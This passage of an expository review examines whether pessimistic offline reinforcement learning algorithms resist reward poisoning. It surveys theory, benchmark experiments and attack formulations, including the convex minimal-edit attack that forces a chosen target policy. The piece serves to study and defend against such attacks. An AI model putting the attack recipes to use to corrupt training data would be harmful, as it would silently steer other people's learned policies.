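# Does pessimism protect offline reinforcement learning from reward poisoning?

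## Offline learning, pessimism and reward poisoning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from rewards, numbers that score the results of its actions. Most reinforcement learning algorithms act, observe the reward and adjust. In offline reinforcement learning, the program instead has to learn a good way of acting only from a fixed record of past behaviour, such as a hospital's treatment logs. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, explain that this is useful when the program interacts with patients, students or customers, because accurate simulators of people are hard to build and an algorithm that experiments on real people can harm them early on, before it has learned much.

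The fixed datasets used in offline learning usually have gaps. Many offline methods handle these gaps through pessimism, choosing the policy with the highest cautious estimate of value rather than the highest average estimate. In reward poisoning, an attacker changes rewards in the training data to alter the learned policy. It is unclear whether pessimism helps against this, because it was designed for missing data rather than false data. A learner that lowers its value estimates for rarely seen actions will also discount false rewards for those actions. That rule gives it no reason to discount false rewards for an action that makes up half the data. *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an attack study, concludes that current offline algorithms are fragile and lists uncertainty-aware modelling among the defences the field needs.

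### States, policies, values and data

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule $P(s'|s,a)$ that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function $r(s,a)$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. In the hospital example, the state might be a patient's test results, the action a dose, and the reward a score for how the patient does. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that picks an action in each state.

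The value function measures how well a policy does in the long run:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t} r_t \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big]$$

The actions follow $\pi$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. (Some papers instead sum undiscounted rewards over a fixed number of steps $H$.) The action value $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the same sum, except that the first action is $a$ and later actions follow $\pi$. An optimal learner could simply take the action with the highest value under the best policy in every state, but offline learners have to estimate those values.

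They do so from a dataset of tuples $(s,a,r,s')$, which record a state, the action taken there, the reward that followed and the next state. $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the pair $(s,a)$ occurs in the dataset. Coverage describes how well the dataset samples the states and actions that a given policy would visit. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, measure coverage by the smallest constant $C$ such that the policy visits no pair more than $C$ times as often as the data source does. $C$ is 1 if the policy produced the data, and infinite if the policy takes an action that the data source never takes. A policy is supported if it stays within the states and actions found in the dataset.

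Steier (2025) points out in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* that an offline learner inherits its coverage from its dataset and cannot improve it. An attacker who edits only rewards cannot change the coverage either, which matters just as much for whether pessimism protects the learner.

### Why rare actions look too good

In the simplest case, with one state and several actions, the natural method is to pick the action with the highest average reward in the record. Rashidinejad and colleagues show how this fails. Suppose the best action always gives a reward of 1/2, and every other action gives 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. If one of the worse actions appears in the record only once, there is a one in four chance that its recorded reward is 1, which makes it look twice as good as the best action. With ten such actions, each recorded once, the chance that at least one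 has a recorded reward of 1 is about 94%. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that the method's expected loss can come close to 0.3, on a reward scale from 0 to 1, even when the best action makes up more than 90% of the data.

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, call this effect spurious correlation. The estimation errors for any one action average out to zero, but taking the maximum over actions selects those whose values are overestimated. The errors compound over many steps because the estimate for each state feeds into the estimates for the states before it. Neural networks add another source of error, which Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, discuss as extrapolation error. A value network produces estimates even for actions that don't appear in the data, and the policy drifts towards the actions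 whose estimates are too high. An online learner would discover the error by trying those actions, but an offline learner can't try them.

The pessimistic remedy is to subtract an uncertainty penalty $b(a)$ from the average recorded reward $\hat r(a)$ before comparing actions. In the version that Rashidinejad and colleagues analyse, the learner picks

$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \big[\hat r(a) - b(a)\big], \qquad b(a) = \sqrt{\frac{\log(2|\mathcal{A}|/\delta)}{2N(a)}}$$

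where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions and $\delta$ is the accepted probability that the bound fails. The quantity in brackets is the lower confidence bound.

For example, suppose there are two actions and $\delta = 0.01$. The good action appears 1,000 times in the data with an average reward of 0.5, so its penalty is about 0.055 and its lower confidence bound is 0.445. The worse action appears once, with a reward of 1. Its penalty is 1.73 and its lower confidence bound is −0.73, so the learner does not choose it. To make the learner prefer the worse action by changing only that entry, an attacker would have to raise its reward to about 2.2, more than twice the maximum allowed.

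Suppose the worse action also occurs 1,000 times, with 250 rewards of one and 750 of zero. The attacker changes 260 of the zeros to ones. This raises the average from 0.25 to 0.51, but the penalty stays at 0.055 because the count is unchanged, and the learner picks the worse action. The penalty therefore made the attack harder when the worse action was rare, but not when it was as common as the better one.

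Increasing the penalty can also stop the learner from improving on the recorded behaviour, which is the reason for using reinforcement learning. Rashidinejad and colleagues observe that as the penalty's scale grows without limit, the learner picks the most frequently recorded action. Reward poisoning can't affect this learner because it no longer uses the rewards, but for the same reason it can't find better actions. A useful defence has to limit the influence of the rewards without removing it entirely.

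### Pessimistic value iteration

Pessimistic value iteration extends the same idea to decisions that run over several steps. In the form that Jin and colleagues give, the algorithm starts at the last step $H$ and works backwards. At each step it does the following:

1. Estimate, for every state and action, the immediate reward plus the value of the next state. With a small number of states this is just an average over the recorded visits to that pair.
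2. Subtract an uncertainty penalty $\Gamma(s,a)$, which in the plain version is of order $H/\sqrt{N(s,a)}$.
3. Clip the result so that it lies between zero and the largest total reward still obtainable.
4. Pick the action with the highest remaining number in each state, store that number as the state's value, and move back one step.

Quadrupling the visits to a pair therefore halves its penalty. Online algorithms often use the same quantity with the opposite sign, as a bonus that encourages exploration. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the offline penalty as a way to identify and rule out poorly visited actions.

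*On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) calls the plain penalty overly pessimistic and sharpens it by replacing the factor $H$ with an estimate of how much the outcomes after each action vary. That estimate uses the learned values, which depend on the recorded rewards, so an attacker who edits the rewards could change the penalty as well as the average.

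Jin and colleagues prove that the resulting policy falls short of the best one by at most

$$2\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\big]$$

which is twice the sum of the penalties that the best policy $\pi^*$ would meet along its own path. Gaps elsewhere in the data do not enter the bound. This is a strong result, and it needs no assumption that the data cover everything. It does need the penalty to be at least as large as the estimation error for every state and action, with high probability.

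It also needs what they call compliance, which means that the recorded rewards and next states must come from the environment in which the policy will act. Whoever collected the data may have chosen the actions in any way, even adversarially. Reward poisoning violates compliance because the recorded rewards no longer come from that environment.

### The learners people use in practice

Counting visits works only when states recur. When states are camera images or joint angles, nearly every one is new, so practical methods need a substitute for the count.

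One substitute is an ensemble, several value networks trained on the same data, whose disagreement is used to measure uncertainty. An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, introduced SAC-N, which scores an action by the lowest of $N$ estimates. Training brings the networks' estimates closer for recorded actions but lets them differ for others, so the minimum falls furthest below the mean on unfamiliar actions. Taking the minimum is roughly the same as subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean. By their formula, the multiple is about 0.6 for two networks, 1.6 for ten and 3 for five hundred. One benchmark task needed five hundred networks. Their second method, EDAC, trains the networks to differ more and needs about a tenth as many. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, found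 that the common practice of training all the networks towards one shared cautious target can turn the intended penalty into a bonus, as it did in 221 of 1,000 toy simulations. Their method, MSG, trains each network separately and uses the mean minus the standard deviation.

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) builds caution directly into the value estimates. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) adds a term to the training objective that lowers the values of actions the current policy favours and raises the values of recorded actions. If the term is strong enough, the estimated value of the policy is a lower bound on its true value, though the estimate for a single action may still be too high. The proof uses counts to determine how strong the term must be, but the algorithm does not compute them.

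TD3+BC constrains the policy instead. It adds a behaviour-cloning term, which penalises departures from the recorded actions, to TD3, a standard online algorithm. The policy maximises $\lambda Q(s,\pi(s)) - (\pi(s)-a)^2$, where $a$ is the recorded action. Apart from rescaling the states, Fujimoto and Gu changed only one line of code in the policy update, and they matched the best methods of the time. The behaviour-cloning term contains no reward, so an attacker who edits rewards can influence the policy only through $Q$.

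Implicit Q-learning (IQL) never evaluates actions outside the dataset during training, according to *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021). To do better than the average recorded behaviour, it uses expectile regression, a form of least squares that gives more weight to the better outcomes in the data.

Pessimistic value iteration, SAC-N, EDAC and MSG are uncertainty-aware learners, meaning that they compute how uncertain their estimates are and use the result to choose a policy. CQL, TD3+BC and IQL are conservative without doing this, although TD3+BC is a borderline case. TD3 takes the smaller of two value estimates, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, so TD3+BC contains a minimal ensemble, but its main protection is imitation. Because CQL doesn't estimate uncertainty, an experiment in which it withstands bad rewards provides little evidence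 about whether an uncertainty estimate would have detected them.

### Who edits the rewards, and how much

In *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack Against Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Gumaste and Singh (2024) give a threat model that fits the offline case well. The attacker might be a dishonest data supplier or one of the people whose feedback becomes the reward. The attacker replaces each recorded reward $r_i$ with $r_i + \Delta_i$ and leaves the states and actions unchanged. They argue that rewards are the easier target because they often come from external sources such as human users.

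Xu and colleagues study a black-box attacker, which has the dataset but cannot watch the training and does not know which algorithm the learner will run. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) analyses a white-box attacker that knows the environment, and then a black-box version that has to estimate the environment before attacking.

Attacks also differ in their goals. A targeted attack, the kind Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues consider, makes the learner adopt one chosen policy. An untargeted attack, like that of Xu and colleagues, only makes the learned policy perform badly on the true reward. The targeted goal is harder to achieve. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues prove that in some environments no small change to the rewards can install the chosen policy, even against an ordinary learner with no defences.

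Their setting is online learning, though, where an attacker can discourage the learner from ever trying good actions, so that it never collects evidence about them. Xu and colleagues point out that an offline attacker cannot do this. If the dataset includes an expert's actions, they stay there however the attacker changes the rewards recorded with them.

The attack budget is the limit on the edits, and papers state it as the share of entries changed, the largest single change, or the sum of all changes. These measures are not interchangeable, so it is easy to go wrong when comparing attack and defence papers that use different ones. In the two-action example, turning 260 zeros into ones changes 13% of the 2,000 entries, with a largest change of 1 and a total of 260. The attacker could get the same average by adding 0.26 to each of the worse action's 1,000 entries. The total is still 260 and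 the largest change drops to 0.26, but half of the dataset is false, and some rewards exceed the legal maximum of 1, which a simple range check would catch. A defence that tolerates edits to 15% of entries covers the first attack but not the second.

### Noise, honest mistakes and attacks

Random noise has no preferred direction, so its effect on an average shrinks as one over the square root of the number of entries. The standard penalty shrinks at the same rate because it is designed to cover this noise. An attacker's edits all push in one direction and do not average out. False rewards of 1 in 26% of an action's entries raise its average by 0.26, whether the action has a thousand entries or a hundred thousand. Over that range, the penalty in the example falls from 0.055 to 0.0055. Collecting more data therefore makes the standard penalty less adequate against an attacker who can edit a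 fixed share of the data.

Many robustness experiments flip the signs of a randomly chosen share of the rewards. Xu and colleagues doubt that such tests reveal enough about a capable attacker, and a short calculation supports them. Flipping a random share $p$ of the signs multiplies every expected reward by $1-2p$. As long as $p$ is below one half, this shrinks the differences between policies but keeps their order, so the best policy on the corrupted rewards is, on average, still the best on the true ones.

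Rewards can also be wrong through honest mistakes. A designer may write down the wrong formula, or a labeller may misread the instructions. The resulting errors are systematic, so more data will not remove them. But nobody chose them to favour a particular policy, and Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which offline learners did well despite wrong rewards. How far that result carries over to rewards chosen to mislead is one of the main points in dispute.

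A careful attacker can also avoid leaving inconsistencies in the data by inventing a false reward function and rewriting every reward to match it. Xu and colleagues observe that the edited dataset is then equivalent to one collected honestly in an environment with the same states, actions and transitions but different rewards. A pessimistic learner's guarantee still holds, but it applies to that invented environment.

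Researchers have taken three positions on whether pessimism protects against reward poisoning. The first is that it does, because it keeps the learner close to the data, where a false reward can do only limited damage. The second is that an attacker can still steer a pessimistic learner, even an uncertainty-aware one, to a policy the attacker chooses. The third is that pessimism protects only if the uncertainty penalty accounts for corrupted data as well as scarce data.

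## The case that pessimism protects

The main evidence that pessimism protects a learner from false rewards comes from experiments without an attacker. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced every reward in standard datasets with a wrong one and trained ordinary offline learners on the result. One task uses the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that should move forward as fast as possible without falling. Negating the true reward penalizes nearly every upright step, so an online learner would learn to fall immediately. An offline learner called ATAC, trained on the same negated reward, learned to hop forward without falling. On one dataset it scored higher than when trained on the true reward. Xu and colleagues cite this work on learners that do well despite wrong rewards.

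Li and colleagues attribute the result to the combination of pessimism and positive data bias. Pessimism gives the learner what they call a survival instinct, a tendency to stay within the data over the long run. Positive data bias means that people collected the data in such a way that a learner that stays within it already behaves well, which is often the case.

### How pessimism confines the policy

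Let $\mu$ be the distribution of states and actions in the data, $r$ the true reward, and $\tilde r$ the recorded reward, which may be wrong. Define a cost $c_\mu(s,a)$ that is 1 if the pair never occurs in the data and 0 if it does. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner comes close to solving

$$\max_{\pi} V^{\pi}_{\tilde r}(d_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V^{\pi}_{c_\mu}(d_0) \le 0$$

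where $d_0$ is the distribution of starting states and the subscript on $V$ shows which quantity the value function adds up. The cost is never negative, so the constraint means that the policy must never leave the data. Within that limit, the learner maximises whatever reward is in the record.

Such a constraint follows from how these algorithms treat unrecorded actions, though none of them includes it explicitly. In the proof, a pessimistic learner must do nearly as well as any well-covered policy under every reward function that matches the record on recorded pairs, including functions that fall as low as $-R$ elsewhere. One of these functions is the recorded reward minus a large penalty for each step outside the data. A policy that does well under that function can rarely take such a step.

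If a task has $H$ steps and all rewards lie between −1 and 1, the total rewards of two policies differ by at most $2H$. A penalty of $2H+1 $ for leaving the data therefore outweighs any gain from leaving, whatever the recorded rewards are. An attacker who could write rewards outside that range could overcome the penalty, but a range check prevents this.

Li and colleagues show that nine algorithms meet the condition when the numbers of states and actions are finite. These include the version of value iteration with lower confidence bounds that Rashidinejad and colleagues analyse, but not CQL or IQL.

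A policy can copy recorded actions and still leave the data. Behaviour cloning, which imitates the recorded actions without using rewards, may take an action that leads to a state where the recording stopped. Avoiding such states requires planning ahead, which a pessimistic learner does through its value estimates.

### The key and the lava

Li and colleagues show the mechanism in a five-by-five grid world, where an agent can step forward or turn. The agent gets +1 for first reaching a key, −1 for touching lava and −0.01 for other moves. Once it reaches the key, it can stay there. They built a dataset of 500 episodes of at most 20 steps each. In 100 episodes the agent takes the best route to the key, and in the other 400 it walks into the lava. An episode ends when the agent touches the lava, and the successful episodes run for the full 20 steps.

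In an experiment by Li and colleagues, behaviour cloning copies the majority behaviour in the data, walks into lava and scores −1.19. Pessimistic value iteration scores 0.92, the best possible return. It scores the same when they replace the recorded rewards with zeros, random numbers or the negatives of the original values.

The lava path ends in a state with no further record, so the learner gives that state a floor value below any return the rewards allow. If every reward is zero, the floor can be −1, and the lava path is worth 0 + (−1) = −1. The key path has a recorded reward of zero at all 20 steps and never reaches such a state, so it is worth 0, and the learner goes to the key. If the rewards are negated, the lava gives +1 and the key −1, so the floor has to be lower. With a floor of −4, and ignoring the small rewards for other moves, the lava path is worth −3 and the key path −1,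 so the learner again chooses the path on which the record continues.

The uncertainty penalty, which shrinks as the number of visits grows, does not help here. Li and colleagues note that the learner doesn't need it because the grid world has no randomness. The penalty even favours the wrong path. Where the two routes split, the data has 400 visits on the lava side and 100 on the key side, so the penalty for heading to the lava is half as large.

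The protection comes from the floor, which Li and colleagues set separately for each type of reward. Jin and colleagues' version of the algorithm sets the floor at zero. With that floor and zero rewards, both paths would be worth zero, and the learner would have no reason to prefer the key. A learner can therefore be pessimistic about rare actions and still lack a survival instinct.

### When staying in the data is enough

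The constraint only keeps the policy inside the data. Whether that is any use depends on which policies fit there, and positive data bias makes this precise. Take a class $\tilde{\mathcal R}$ of rewards that might appear in the record. The distribution $\mu$ is $\frac{1}{\epsilon}$-positively biased with respect to that class if, for every $\delta \ge 0$,

$$V^{\pi}_r(d_0) \ge V^{\pi^*}_r(d_0) - \epsilon - O(\delta) \quad \text{for all } \tilde r \in \tilde{\mathcal R} \text{ and all } \pi \in \Pi_\delta(\tilde r)$$

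Here $\Pi_\delta(\tilde r)$ is the set of policies that come within $\delta$ of solving the constrained problem for $\tilde r$. The bias is strong if a pessimistic learner loses only about $\epsilon$ on the true reward, even when it is given the most harmful reward in the class and returns the worst policy in $\Pi_\delta(\tilde r)$.

The main theorem combines the two parts. Suppose the data cover the best policy, the distribution is positively biased, and the learner is pessimistic enough. Then for any recorded reward in the class, with high probability, the learned policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

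$$V^{\pi^*}_r(d_0) - V^{\hat\pi}_r(d_0) \le \epsilon + O(\iota)$$

and its discounted probability of ever leaving the data is at most of order $\iota$. The error $\iota$ goes to zero as the dataset and the degree of pessimism grow. (The informal version of the theorem leaves out $\epsilon$.)

Li and colleagues draw from this the corollary that offline learning is "doubly robust", a name they borrow from methods for evaluating policies offline:

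$$\tilde r = r \;\;\text{or}\;\; \epsilon \approx 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad V^{\pi^*}_r(d_0) - V^{\hat\pi}_r(d_0) \approx 0$$

Either correct rewards or positively biased data will do.

Data can acquire this bias in several ways. If the best policy alone produced the data, a learner can stay within the data only by following that policy. The bias can also come from length bias, where longer recorded runs are also better runs. This happens when people cut bad runs short, as in the grid world, or when a robot's run ends because it fell. The people or programs that collect such data don't need to be experts, as long as their runs end when things go wrong.

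For both sources, Li and colleagues prove the bias for every reward function with values between −1 and 1, including any an attacker could choose. False rewards within that range therefore cannot lead to a bad policy on such a dataset. This is the strongest result for the view that pessimism protects.

### Training on wrong rewards

Li and colleagues tested five learners (CQL, IQL, ATAC, PSPI and the decision transformer) with three kinds of wrong reward: zero everywhere, a random number between 0 and 1 for each entry, and the negative of the true reward. ATAC and PSPI are provably pessimistic. Training pushes their value estimate as low as the data allow and improves the policy under that estimate. ATAC measures value relative to the recorded behaviour, while PSPI uses the value itself. The decision transformer, a sequence model that predicts actions for a requested total reward, contains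 no pessimism. None of the five is an ensemble method like SAC-N, EDAC or MSG, so the experiments do not directly test the uncertainty-aware learners people use in practice.

They ran the learners on two benchmarks, D4RL and Meta-World, and trained about 16,000 agents. That count includes a smaller set of safety experiments and the runs used only to choose settings. The D4RL part used three simulated robots (the hopper, the two-legged walker2d and the halfcheetah), with five datasets for each. Scores run from about 0 for random behaviour to about 100 for an expert. The table gives mean scores over ten training runs for a dataset where the effect is strong and one where it fails.

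| Dataset | Learner | True reward | True reward, falls removed | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium | ATAC | 84.8 | 88.1 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| | PSPI | 94.5 | 87.2 | 88.4 | 92.7 | 89.4 |
| | IQL | 57.4 | 43.0 | 53.1 | 59.0 | 63.0 |
| | CQL | 85.0 | 46.3 | 55.0 | 36.9 | 89.0 |
| | Decision transformer | 62.4 | – | 63.5 | 63.3 | 62.6 |
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | ATAC | 91.5 | – | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
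| | PSPI | 86.7 | – | 52.6 | 49.8 | 42.2 |
| | IQL | 94.8 | – | 56.5 | 70.8 | 37.9 |
| | CQL | 75.2 | – | 81.2 | 69.6 | 42.4 |
| | Decision transformer | 78.8 | – | 81.1 | 79.6 | 78.3 |

The recorded runs in hopper-medium average 44.3, and behaviour cloning scores 53.3. ATAC and PSPI score far above both with every wrong reward, so imitation alone can't explain their results. The recorded runs last an average of 457 steps out of a possible 1,000, while ATAC's policies average at least 997 with each wrong reward. In the data, a run's score is almost proportional to its length, so a policy that stays upright also scores well. IQL scores close to behaviour cloning, and CQL varies a lot. The decision transformer hardly responds to the rewards, but pessimism can't be the reason.

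The halfcheetah's episodes always last 1,000 steps, so its data have no length bias. The medium-expert dataset mixes runs from a mediocre policy, which average 40.7, with runs from an expert, which average 88.1. With negated rewards, ATAC, PSPI, IQL and CQL all scored between 37.9 and 42.4, about the level of the mediocre policy. This fits the constrained problem well, because the learners stayed within the data and the false rewards determined which part of it they followed.

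A third dataset, hopper-medium-replay, combines the behaviour of many policies, so it contains several ways to stay upright. PSPI scored 101.4 with the true reward and 31.0 with the negated one, though its policies stayed upright for all 1,000 steps in both cases. The true reward includes 1 for each upright step plus the forward speed, and a score of 31 over a full-length run is about what the hopper would get for standing still. The more diverse data let PSPI gain more from correct rewards than it did on hopper-medium, where it scored 94.5, but also lose more from false ones.

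Li and colleagues recorded 110 runs for each of 15 goal-directed robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, most of them from a scripted policy with added noise. Failed runs stopped after 500 steps, while successful runs ended with a signal that the learner treats as staying at the goal forever. Random or negated rewards favour failure, because a long failed run then has a higher recorded total than a quick success. On the peg-insertion task, ATAC still succeeded 92% of the time with negated rewards, compared with 82% with true rewards and 58% for cloning. IQL's success rate fell from 60% with true rewards to 11% with negated rewards.

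To compare datasets, Li and colleagues propose a measure of data bias based on the worst of the three results:

$$\text{estimated bias} = \frac{\hat J^*}{\max\{\hat J^* - \min(J_{\text{zero}}, J_{\text{rand}}, J_{\text{neg}}),\; 0\}}$$

$\hat J^*$ is an estimate of the best possible return, and each $J$ is the true return of the policy learned from one wrong reward. The measure is infinite if even the worst of these policies matches the best return. Using normalised scores and taking 100 as the best, the measure is roughly 12 for ATAC on hopper-medium and about 1.7 on halfcheetah-medium-expert. It drops to 1.6 for CQL on hopper-medium, so it depends on the learner as well as the data. These figures cover only three wrong rewards, while the definition takes the worst over a whole class, so other rewards could do more damage than the figures suggest. Someone who has only a poisoned dataset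 can't compute the measure, because it requires the true return.

### Help that did not come from the rewards

The learners in these experiments had some help that a victim of poisoning might not have. For the hopper and walker2d, Li and colleagues removed the terminal transitions, the entries where the robot falls, from every dataset with wrong rewards. They had good reason to, because a terminal entry marks a state in which the episode ends for good, so falling would count as a way of staying in the data forever. With those entries removed, a fall leads out of the data.

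This means that someone decided, without using the rewards, which endings were bad. In Meta-World, Li and colleagues made the same kind of decision about good endings by adding a terminal signal for reaching the goal. They say that data from the original environment, where every run has the same length, generally have no positive bias. An attacker who edits only rewards cannot undo either step, so a defender could use both. But the defender would have to know which endings are failures, and the protection would then come partly from that knowledge.

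Removing the falls also makes it harder to see what the wrong rewards did. When the rewards are true, the removal barely changes the scores of ATAC and PSPI, as the table shows for hopper-medium, but it greatly lowers those of CQL and IQL. On walker2d-medium, CQL scores 81.4 with the original data. Once the falls are removed, it scores 2.1 with true rewards and between 1.2 and 14.5 with wrong ones. Because the drop occurs even with true rewards, we can infer little from it about CQL's sensitivity to rewards.

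The choice of settings matters even more for poisoning. For every learner except the decision transformer, Li and colleagues tried up to four settings that control the degree of pessimism, separately for each dataset and type of reward. They kept the one with the best true score, then trained ten new agents with it. For ATAC on hopper-medium, the chosen value was 100 with zero rewards and 1 with negated rewards. A poisoning victim sees only the false rewards, so they couldn't choose this way. The results show that some level of pessimism works for each wrong reward, which is weaker than showing that one level, fixed in advance, works for all of them.

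### What other researchers found

In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) had independently found part of the same effect. They set every reward in D4RL tasks to zero or to the dataset's average, and many offline learners still performed well. The most relevant exception was Maze2D, where an agent travels to randomly placed goals. The data contain routes to many places, so the agent cannot tell from them which place is the goal, and performance dropped significantly.

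Later papers on learning rewards from human preferences treat the effect as a fault in the benchmark. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) collected new datasets because D4RL scores can be high even when the rewards are wrong. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) mainly used a different benchmark, the DeepMind Control Suite, to avoid what it calls the "survival instinct issue". *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) trained IQL on zeroed rewards as a control. For most of its tasks, zero rewards mark the lower end of performance and true rewards the upper end, so the rewards usually matter. These choices suggest that the effect is real and well known, and that researchers can avoid it by choosing different data. A learner that withstands false rewards on D4RL may do so because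 of the dataset.

The effect seems weaker in a driving task. *Offline Reinforcement Learning using Human-Aligned Reward Labeling for Autonomous Emergency Braking* (2025) compared three learners on data with zero reward labels. The zero labels hurt IQL and CQL significantly more than BPPO, a method that gives more weight to actions with better-than-average returns. The paper suggests that errors from the zero labels build up when a learner estimates each state's value from the value of the next state. It measured reward during training, which is a rough guide to the final policy's quality.

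Results under random corruption are similar. *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption* (2023) randomly corrupted states, actions, rewards and next states. EDAC and MSG, two uncertainty-aware ensembles, were vulnerable, especially to false states and next states, while IQL was more robust to false rewards. Further tests indicated that IQL's robustness came mainly from learning its policy by a weighted form of imitation. This supports the idea that staying close to the data protects a learner, but it is not evidence that uncertainty estimates do. *Uncertainty-based Offline Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Robustness under Diverse Data Corruptions* (2024) tested a harsher form of reward corruption because earlier work had found offline learners insensitive to small reward changes.

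### From wrong rewards to poisoned rewards

Part of the theory applies directly to poisoning. The proof that the learned policy stays within the data does not depend on positive bias, so an attacker whose false rewards stay within the assumed range can influence only which supported policy the learner picks. If the data contain only safe states, and some safe policy stays within them, the learned policy should be safe with high probability whatever those rewards are. This would protect a hospital that had removed every record of a dangerous dose from its data.

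In practice the confinement is incomplete. Li and colleagues tested it on 16 tasks from SafetyGymnasium, a benchmark that counts unsafe events as costs. They deleted every entry with a cost and trained on the true rewards. ATAC's average cost was within the limit on nine tasks and PSPI's on six, while the best specialised safety method for each task stayed within it on seven. On the four tasks that involve moving in a circle, the two learners' costs were about two to six times the limit.

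The theory also bounds the damage from small edits. Suppose an attacker can shift the recorded reward of each state and action by at most $\epsilon_1$. One of the results on data bias then implies a loss of at most $2\epsilon_1/(1-\gamma)$, apart from the statistical error. The largest possible return is $1/(1-\gamma)$, so shifts of up to 0.05 cause a loss of at most a tenth of it. Pessimism contributes by helping the learner find a policy close to the best one the data supports, despite the gaps in the data. The bound is little use when the attacker is limited only in the share of entries they can change, because they can concentrate a small share on one action and change its average reward completely.

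Whether the guarantee covers large edits depends on the class of rewards in the definition. If the attacker may write any reward between −1 and 1, the class includes the all-zero reward. Under that reward, every supported policy solves the constrained problem equally well, and the definition takes the worst of them. The data are then positively biased only if every supported policy is nearly optimal. If even one supported policy is bad, an attacker can make it the solution of the constrained problem by assigning a reward of 1 to its actions and −1 to all others. Attacks like that of Xu and colleagues search for such policies. The guarantee against an unrestricted attacker therefore holds only when the learner could have done well without rewards.

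None of the three wrong rewards came from an attacker who studied the data or the learner. Zero rewards favour no policy, and random rewards, which average 1/2 everywhere, mostly favour staying alive. The negated reward is a harder test, because a learner that maximised it exactly over the supported policies would return the one with the lowest true reward. ATAC's score of 91.5 on hopper-medium is therefore some evidence that the dataset does not contain a much worse way to stay upright.

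But real learners solve the problem only approximately. On hopper-medium, CQL scored 89.0 with negated rewards but fell to 36.9 with random ones, which could not happen with an exact solver. An attacker who knows or can guess the learner's errors may find rewards that do more damage than negation. The experiments also test nothing like a targeted attack.

Another gap in the proof is that it treats the recorded reward as fixed before the data are drawn. The theorem guarantees that, for any such reward, the learner succeeds with high probability over the random draw of the data. But a poisoning attacker sees the data before choosing the rewards, and can therefore pick rewards that exploit the chance errors in that particular dataset. With a small number of states, a bound that holds for all rewards at once could probably close this gap, but it would require a larger penalty.

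## The case that pessimistic learners can be steered

Li and colleagues tested wrong rewards that were not chosen to promote a particular policy. In *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019) had already studied an attacker who reads the whole dataset and looks for the smallest change to the rewards that will make the learner adopt a target policy $\pi^\dagger$. Their learners were not pessimistic. In *Reward-Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, McMahan and colleagues (2023) extended the attack to pessimistic learners and proved that it still succeeds if the dataset contains enough samples of every action.

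An attack can be possible in principle and still require more reward tampering than most attackers could manage. So the proof leaves open how much more tampering is needed against a pessimistic learner, which depends heavily on how often the dataset records the action the attacker wants to promote.

### An attack on learners that trust averages

The simplest learner that Ma and colleagues attack works with a finite number of states and actions. It estimates transition probabilities from how often each transition occurs in the data, and estimates the reward for each state and action by averaging the recorded rewards. It then computes the best policy as if these estimates were exact. Pessimism was meant to improve on this kind of point-estimate learner.

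The attacker solves

$$\min_{r}\ \|r-r^0\|_{\alpha} \quad\text{subject to}\quad Q(s,\pi^\dagger(s)) \ge Q(s,a)+\varepsilon \quad\text{for all } s \text{ and all } a\neq\pi^\dagger(s)$$

where $r^0$ is the list of original rewards, $r$ is the edited list, and $Q$ holds the action values that the learner will compute from the edited data. The small margin $\varepsilon$ rules out ties. The number $\alpha$ fixes how the attack budget counts edits: $\alpha=1$ adds up all the changes, and $\alpha=\infty$ looks only at the largest one.

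Action values are usually hard to optimise over, because each one depends on a maximum over the actions in the next state. Here the constraints force the target action to have the highest value, so the attacker can replace the maximum with that action's value. Every action value is then a linear function of the rewards. This makes the problem convex, and a standard solver can find the attack that changes the rewards least.

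A solution always exists if the dataset contains every state and action at least once. To prove it, Ma and colleagues give every target action the value $\varepsilon$ and every other action the value 0, then work out which rewards would produce those values. The answer is $(1-\gamma)\varepsilon$ for target actions and $-\gamma\varepsilon$ for the others. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, these are 0.01 and −0.09, so a check for extreme rewards would find nothing. This attack rewrites the whole dataset, but the cheapest one can change much less. Its cost lies between two bounds:

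$$\tfrac12(1-\gamma)\,\Delta\,N_{\min}^{1/\alpha}\ \le\ \text{cost}\ \le\ \tfrac12(1+\gamma)\,\Delta\,T^{1/\alpha}$$

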